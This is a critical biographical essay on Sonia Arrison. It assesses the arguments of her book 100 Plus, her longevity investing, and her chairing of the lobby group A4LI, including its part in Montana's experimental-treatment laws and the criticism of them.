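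Her argument also depends on people staying healthy and continuing to work. Someone who retired at 65 and lived to 150 would draw a pension for 85 years. A long, hostile review in the Claremont Review of Books complained that she assumed health would keep pace with lifespan, and that she dealt with retirement by noting that savings would earn interest for longer. In Reason's *Happy 150th Birthday!*, she said that new organs and cures for cancer would extend health and lifespan together, but a new heart doesn't help a failing brain, which surgeons can't replace. She was more careful about medical costs, which she said could rise or fall. An engineered heart might save money if one operation replaced years of drugs and emergency visits.

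### Innovation, family and religion

Arrison called innovation a "late-peak field". Leonardo was 51 when he painted the Mona Lisa, and Benjamin Franklin was 46 when he flew his kite and 78 when he invented bifocals. Many others did major work young, including Einstein at 26. Benjamin Jones, an economist whose work she noted on her blog, found that great discoveries now come later in life, but he attributed this mainly to scientists starting later because they have more to learn first. He found no matching rise in output at older ages.

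There is also evidence that established people hold back newcomers. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when a star life scientist died early, outsiders entered the field and produced unusually influential papers. Arrison told Lifespan.io that she didn't expect this sort of problem, because older people would be wise enough not to shut out the young. That is a hope about their character, but people can keep tenure and seniority whether or not they are wise in this way.

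Arrison argued that a degree pays better if the graduate can use it for 40 more years instead of 20, and that long-lived people would return to study for second careers. The Claremont reviewer objected that graduates earn more partly because other people aren't graduates. The objection is fair as it applies to wages, but retraining for a different job can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's standing relative to other workers.

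Arrison expected people to marry later and new phases of life to emerge, as adolescence once did. She also thought motherhood at 70 would become possible, because at about that age the womb still works and only the eggs fail. She was right about the womb. In 2023 a 70-year-old woman in Uganda gave birth to twins using a donor's egg, but nobody has made a 70-year-old's own eggs usable.

Arrison first thought that people further from death would care less about an afterlife. She changed her mind because, by her figures, about 90 percent of the world had remained religious while life expectancy doubled. She concluded that faiths offering purpose would do better than those centred on the next life. Her percentage was too high. The Pew Research Center counted roughly a quarter of the world's people as having no religion in 2020, and several of the longest-lived countries, including Japan and Sweden,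 are among the least devout. Those countries also differ from others in wealth and schooling, so her original idea isn't proved, but she dropped it too quickly.

### Population and pollution

Arrison told the Summit that the UN expected fertility to fall below the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman by 2050, and that population was therefore "projected to shrink by 2050". The second claim was wrong. In 2011 the UN projected about 9.3 billion people in 2050 and more than 10 billion in 2100, because a population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after fertility falls. In 2024 it projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

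She also argued that heavy population growth comes from births, not from fewer deaths. If the number of births each year stays constant, the population eventually equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 therefore multiplies the population by 1.875, and growth then stops because deaths have caught up with births. If births increase by 1 percent a year and life expectancy stays at 80, the population doubles about every 70 years and never levels off.

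Arrison's principle is correct, but it doesn't support her conclusion that population "could increase a little bit", since nearly twice as many people is a large increase. Low fertility does help her case, because it makes each new generation smaller. Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova calculated in 2010 that if Swedes stopped ageing at 60 and kept having children at the 2005 rate, Sweden's population would grow by only 22 percent in a century. That result would be weaker if women could have children at 70, as Arrison acknowledged.

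Arrison answered the worry about resources by arguing that people invent substitutes for what runs short, which is why Malthus was wrong about food. On pollution, she cited the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to insist on cleaner air. She said that few scholars doubted the curve and that they argued mainly about the income at which pollution starts to fall. But the economist David Stern had argued in 2004 that the statistical evidence for the curve was weak. The curve fits the coal smoke in her example fairly well, but it fits carbon dioxide much less well, because the harm spreads across the world and a country that cuts its emissions gets only a little of the benefit.

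### Who would get it first

Arrison took unequal access more seriously than any other objection. She pointed out that an Asian-American woman in New Jersey could expect to live to 91 and a Native American man in South Dakota to 58. She warned that if the rich got longevity treatments long before the poor, people might think they were fighting for their lives.

She still expected the gap to be short. Electricity took 46 years to reach a quarter of Americans, telephones 35, personal computers 16, mobile phones 13 and internet access seven. In a blog post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Great Deal of What People Say About Radical Life Extension*, she added that AIDS drugs had fallen from about $30,000 per patient a year to $100, and that wealthy early buyers sustain a new product until its price falls. One reader asked about the other three quarters of Americans and everyone outside the country.

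The AIDS drugs are her best example, but they are evidence against leaving access to the market. Indian makers of generic drugs drove much of the fall in price, after campaigns by patients and governments, and foreign aid paid for a large share of treatment in poor countries. Without that kind of pressure, medicines don't fall in price as phones do. The haemophilia B gene therapy went on sale at $3.5 million a dose. Congdon reports in *The Ethics of Extending Life* that high costs and differences in health literacy could leave longevity medicine largely to wealthy, well-educated people. In the United States, men in the top 1 percent of earners already outlive those in the bottom 1 percent by 14.6 years.

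Arrison later moved partly towards her critics' position. She told Lifespan.io that there must be ways to make sure treatments reach everyone in a reasonable time, but she still hoped that biotechnologies that rely heavily on digital tools would spread as digital products had.

### The moral objection and the reviews

When people called a life of 150 years unnatural, Arrison asked which life expectancy was natural: 18 in the Cro-Magnon era, 30 in the Renaissance, 43 in 1850 or 80 now. The low early averages mostly reflect deaths in childhood. Plenty of adults in 1850 lived into their sixties and seventies, so the figures don't show that old age now comes much later. Her stronger reply was that people already wear glasses and have eye surgery, and nobody thinks they should stop because it is unnatural.

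The book is harsher towards opponents. According to the Claremont review, Arrison wrote that if we can help others put off death, "not pursuing that goal is tantamount to murder". By that standard, people who spend money on malaria nets instead of funding the research would also be murderers. The philosopher Michael Sandel defends the "gifted character of human powers", and she replied that it is "no particular 'gift'" to die at 80 instead of 150. But Sandel's sentence is about parents who choose their children's genes.

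The Claremont reviewer argued that people should accept being "only human" and live by reason and tradition. That may be wise advice about dying, but it gives no reason to accept 80 years and refuse 90. The reviewer's better complaint was that Arrison solved each problem with a correlation. In the reviewer's account, she concluded that longer lives must be good for the planet because longevity goes with wealth, wealth with education, and education with care for the environment. This criticism applies most to the economic and environmental chapters.

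Other reviews were friendlier. The Portland Book Review described Arrison as "tumbling over herself with optimism" but found the medical studies compelling. Nick Schulz reviewed the book in the Wall Street Journal and Olshansky in New Scientist, both in August 2011. Arrison's website quotes their praise with cuts, so the excerpts are a poor guide to either man's full verdict, and Olshansky's bet shows that he didn't share her forecast.

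A Product Hunt user later asked Arrison which criticisms she had sympathy for, and she didn't name one. She said that most people "aren't that critical", and that those who are usually doubt the technology or don't like their lives, two reasons that don't include Sandel's objection to mastery over nature.

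## Publishing, investment and lobbying for longevity, 2012 to 2026

After *100 Plus*, Arrison both wrote for publications and ran them. She was editor in chief of The Bold Italic, an online magazine about San Francisco, and co-founded Unsugarcoat Media, which the publishing platform Medium later bought. The dates are approximate, but she was editing the magazine by 2020, while still a trustee of Singularity University. Metacast's *Aging Goes to Washington!* (2022), the notes to a podcast from that March, describes Unsugarcoat as already sold.

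### From author to investor

Arrison came to investing through Ryan Bethencourt, a co-founder of IndieBio, a San Francisco programme that gives new biology companies funding and laboratory space. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of one of her talks, she joined a project of his there and became his first investor. That led her to become an angel investor, putting her own money into very young companies. She had realised how many longevity companies an investor could now back, and preferred investing to writing another book. By 2018, L200 described her as an investor.

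She invests through 100 Plus Capital, which she founded, and was representing it in talks by 2021. The investment group Portfolia lists her with two of its funds, Active Aging & Longevity and Women's Health IV, in its profile *Sonia Arrison*. It also calls her an adviser to Felicis Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, and to Bioverge, which invests in companies that combine biology and technology. The undated profile must be from about 2022 or later because it mentions the lobbying group she chairs.

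Neither Arrison nor 100 Plus Capital appears to have published a list of the companies she has backed, and Portfolia's profile doesn't link her to any particular one. Her record as an investor is therefore unknown, though she has described how she chooses companies.

In her Lifespan.io interview, *Sonia Arrison*, she said she doesn't fund "science projects", meaning work that may need another five or ten years to become a business, and that a company must have a product somebody can sell. Because she makes few investments, she wants each one to change a great deal if it works, and she accepts that many are very risky. She also judges the team, mostly by meeting it. She considers it a bad sign when founders argue with each other during a pitch, or when a professor has a great idea but no plan. She finds it painful to reject a company for its team, because the founders never change the team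 and instead look for another investor.

The first two tests conflict in this field. A drug that slowed human ageing would change more than almost any other product, but proving that it worked could easily take longer than ten years, and regulators don't treat ageing as a disease. An investor who applies both tests will probably choose companies that treat one disease and hope to do more later.

Arrison also told Lifespan.io that the longevity field still has "snake oil", and that investors can check a software company's claims faster and more easily than a biology company's. Patients would have even more trouble than professional investors telling which treatments work.

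### Board seats

Undated biographies don't reliably show which posts Arrison still holds. Foresight's profile, *Sonia Arrison*, calls her a director of the institute and lists a talk she gave in December 2025, so that seat looks current. But the text above the list is old. It places Singularity University in Mountain View, which the university left in 2019, and doesn't mention her lobbying group. That text and Portfolia's profile are the two sources for her seat on the board of the Thiel Foundation. Portfolia's profile means she probably held the seat in 2022 or later, but it is uncertain whether she still holds it in late 2026.

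### The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives

Looking back on the decade after her book, Arrison was pleased with the science and the companies but said that public policy and regulation had not kept up. Dylan Livingston, a political organiser then about 24, had founded the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI) to work on this, and he launched it publicly in January 2022, according to InsideTracker's *Building a Blueprint for Longer Lives Through Public Policy*. Arrison has been involved since the beginning and chairs the board. A4LI (2026) still named her as chair in a press release of 19 February 2026, and there is no sign that she has left since.

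A4LI is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that may lobby for its cause without limit and take part in elections as long as that isn't its main activity, but whose donors usually can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. A charity, or 501(c)(3), may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. Arrison said the status allowed A4LI to lobby politicians directly, but charities can do some of that too, so the freedom to take part in elections is the bigger difference. She said A4LI might create a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and would keep a database of which politicians were "pro-longevity". A4LI's summary of its progress in February 2026 mentions neither the super PAC nor the database.

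At the launch, two former congressmen, the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Steve Israel, agreed with each other, which Israel said surprised him. Arrison called ageing one of the last issues on which both parties can agree. She argued that everybody wants to be healthy and nobody wants to watch a relative suffer from Alzheimer's. She also expected each side to have its own reasons for support. Conservatives would like the economic gains and a workforce healthy enough to compete with China, and she could imagine military leaders backing the research for national security. People on the left would care more about giving everyone an equal start, and money saved on Medicare could pay for schools and universal kindergarten. She preferred the word "healthspan" to "longevity" because health is what most people care about.

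The promised savings are less certain than she suggested. In *100 Plus* she had accepted that longer lives could raise or lower medical costs, but here she assumed that costs would fall. It is also easy to agree on a goal before anyone has to pay for it. A national poll that A4LI commissioned in 2022 found broad support in both parties for research into longer healthy lives, but politicians can't tell from such general support what voters would give up to fund the research.

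Her view of government had also changed. At the Pacific Research Institute, she mostly wanted it to stay out of technology markets. When Lifespan.io asked whether conservatives would put a lot of public money into longevity, she said she thought they would once they understood it. A4LI has proposed a new national institute for longevity research and a special approval route for longevity medicines. The approval route is closer to her earlier work because it would ease a rule instead of creating a programme.

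The main obstacle may be the lack of biomarkers of ageing, rather than money or approval. Lifespan.io's *Longevity Gets Political at an Unprecedented DC Event* cites a survey in which experts ranked the lack of biomarkers first, narrowly ahead of lack of funding. A good biomarker, such as a blood test, would show within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Without one, a company has to wait years to see whether people stay healthy or live longer, however helpful the regulator is. Public research money could help to find such a measure, so A4LI's funding campaign is probably more useful for now than a quicker approval route.

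In Washington, A4LI's main result is the Longevity Science Caucus, a group of sympathetic members of Congress. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, announced it in February 2023 with Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, as co-chair, so it is bipartisan, as Arrison hoped. A4LI also takes credit for helping to relaunch it in 2025, a routine step because House caucuses have to register again with each new Congress. By March 2026 it had eight members, according to Free Radicals' *Longevity politics with the Forbes 30U30 lobbyist changing DC* (2026). That is a small start in a House of 435, and a caucus can't pass laws or fund research.

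### Montana's law on experimental treatments

A4LI has had more effect in Montana. In 2015 the state passed a "right to try" law that let terminally ill patients take drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. The drug had to have completed a Phase 1 trial, the first and smallest stage of testing in people, and still be in an FDA-approved trial. In 2023 Senate Bill 422 removed the requirement that patients be terminally ill. According to Lifespan.io's *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, the bill had substantial support from both parties.

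A second bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025), lets clinics make a business of this. A company can apply for a licence to run an "experimental treatment center" for $10,000 and renew it for $5,000 a year. The state must decide on the application within 90 days. Patients need a recommendation from the health worker treating them and must give informed consent. They must have "evaluated" the approved alternatives but don't have to try them first, and they don't need to be ill. A centre can agree any payment arrangement with them, including digital currencies. Under the act, a treatment no longer has to be in an FDA-approved trial if a qualified medical institution has documented its safety.

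The renumbering of the consent section indicates that legislators deleted an older requirement to warn patients that new, unanticipated or worse symptoms might result. Patients must still hear about the best and worst outcomes. The deletion makes little sense if the aim is informed choice, because that is the most important warning for a drug that only a few people have taken.

The law's provision for people who can't pay is small. Each centre must spend 2 percent of its net profit on free treatment for Montana residents or pay the same amount into a fund for health-insurance premiums. A centre with a profit of $1 million would owe $20,000, less than a tenth of the recent median price of new drugs for rare diseases, which MIT Technology Review put at $218,872. That will do little to provide the wide access Arrison has called for.

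#### A4LI's part in it

A4LI announced its "involvement in the drafting" of the 2023 bill when Senator Ken Bogner introduced it. But Bogner told MIT Technology Review, in remarks quoted by Science-Based Medicine, that he had already started working on a bill when A4LI contacted him. The group then put him in touch with people who helped draft the text and testified for it. A4LI therefore helped shape the law but didn't originate it. None of these accounts describes Arrison herself drafting the bill or testifying for it, though she was already the group's chair.

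Niklas Anzinger, an investor who runs a community in Honduras with its own gene-therapy clinic, seems to be the more important figure for the 2025 law. He became involved after the first bill passed. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) quotes him as saying that before that, Montana "had only existed in my imagination".

The second bill was a harder test of Arrison's idea that longevity unites the parties. It attracted venture capitalists and biotech companies from around the country, but legislators in both parties were sceptical, according to White (2025) in *Morals in medicine*, and it passed only narrowly. They objected to the sale of unproven treatments, but the goal of longer, healthier lives was no more controversial than before.

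#### The critics and the review board

The state's final rules took effect in July 2026 and added a safeguard missing from the act. Every centre must use a review board whose members have no financial interest in the centre, and the board must publish a yearly summary of safety results. Anzinger's organisation, Infinita, set up the first board, which charges $12,500 per application. One of its five members is Matt Kaeberlein, a respected ageing researcher at the University of Washington who joined A4LI's board of directors in April 2024. The rule bars only financial interests in the centre under review, so an advocate of the law can still review treatments offered under it.

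The most detailed criticism comes from David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine. He mainly argues that a Phase 1 trial shows very little, because it may include only ten people and is meant to find a tolerable dose and catch common, serious side effects. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, there is about a 35 percent chance that a trial of ten people will show no serious harm. Phase 1 trials also do not establish that a drug works, and most drugs that pass them fail later.

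Gorski also objects to the prices. The FDA's existing expanded access programme lets seriously ill patients get experimental drugs, but companies may charge only their costs, whereas in Montana they can charge whatever patients will pay. Gorski expects families to raise money online for drugs that probably won't help. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told MIT Technology Review he was concerned about the law, and the law professor Sharona Hoffman said it "could endanger patients", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman discusses Montana passing bill* (2025).

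Kaeberlein answers that people already buy unproven treatments from clinics abroad or unsupervised practitioners. Montana offers them independent review, a doctor's oversight and proper records. He sees the freedom to set prices as an advantage because it gives companies a reason to take part, which expanded access mostly doesn't do.

For someone who would otherwise fly to Honduras, he is probably right. But the law will also attract people who would never have gone abroad, including healthy people who want to live longer, and their alternative is to take nothing. A healthy person of 50 has much more to lose than a dying patient, who may reasonably accept a large unknown risk. The records will help to spot harm, but they can't show whether a drug slows ageing, because paying customers choose the treatment themselves and there is no similar untreated group to compare them with.

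Much also depends on the review boards. Gorski accepts that the first board's members look mostly unobjectionable. But Anzinger has said other groups are free to form their own boards, and nothing obvious prevents a company rejected by one board from applying to another. If companies did that, strict boards would lose fees to lenient ones.

Federal law is another uncertainty. The board's approval gives a drug no federal standing, and the federal right-to-try act covers only patients with life-threatening conditions. The law firm Goodwin asks in *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) whether Montana is testing the limits of the FDA's traditional role as gatekeeper. By September the board had approved a first drug. Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, expected the first clinic to open around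 the end of the year, so there are no patient results yet to resolve these uncertainties.

### Investor and lobbyist

Arrison lobbies for policies that could make companies of the kind she invests in more valuable. A4LI's leaders have been fairly open about the benefit to such companies. In Metacast's notes to her 2022 podcast with Livingston, an unnamed speaker says biotech companies will gain from such lobbying through "a smoother regulatory environment" and perhaps more legitimacy for their products. Her fellow directors, who have similar interests, include Joe Betts-LaCroix, who runs Retro Biosciences, Eric Morgen, the chief operating officer of BioAge Labs, and Karl Pfleger, a prolific investor in longevity companies.

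A4LI's *H-SPAN Podcast EP 4* (2023) introduces Arrison as both the group's chair and the founder of 100 Plus Capital, so her financial interest is public in general terms. Without a list of her investments, though, a legislator can't tell whether a particular proposal would help a company she partly owns. Lifespan.io asked her about both investing and lobbying in one interview, but not about how she keeps the two separate, and she doesn't appear to have addressed the question in public.

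Arrison had been writing about longevity for years before she started investing in it, so money doesn't explain her interest, but it could influence which policies she puts first. Easier approval helps companies that are close to selling a product, the kind she says she funds, while research grants help the "science projects" she turns down. A4LI has asked for both. In 2025 she spoke at two Foresight events, first about investing in longevity companies and then, at Vision Weekend in December, on *Lobbying for Longevity Progress*.
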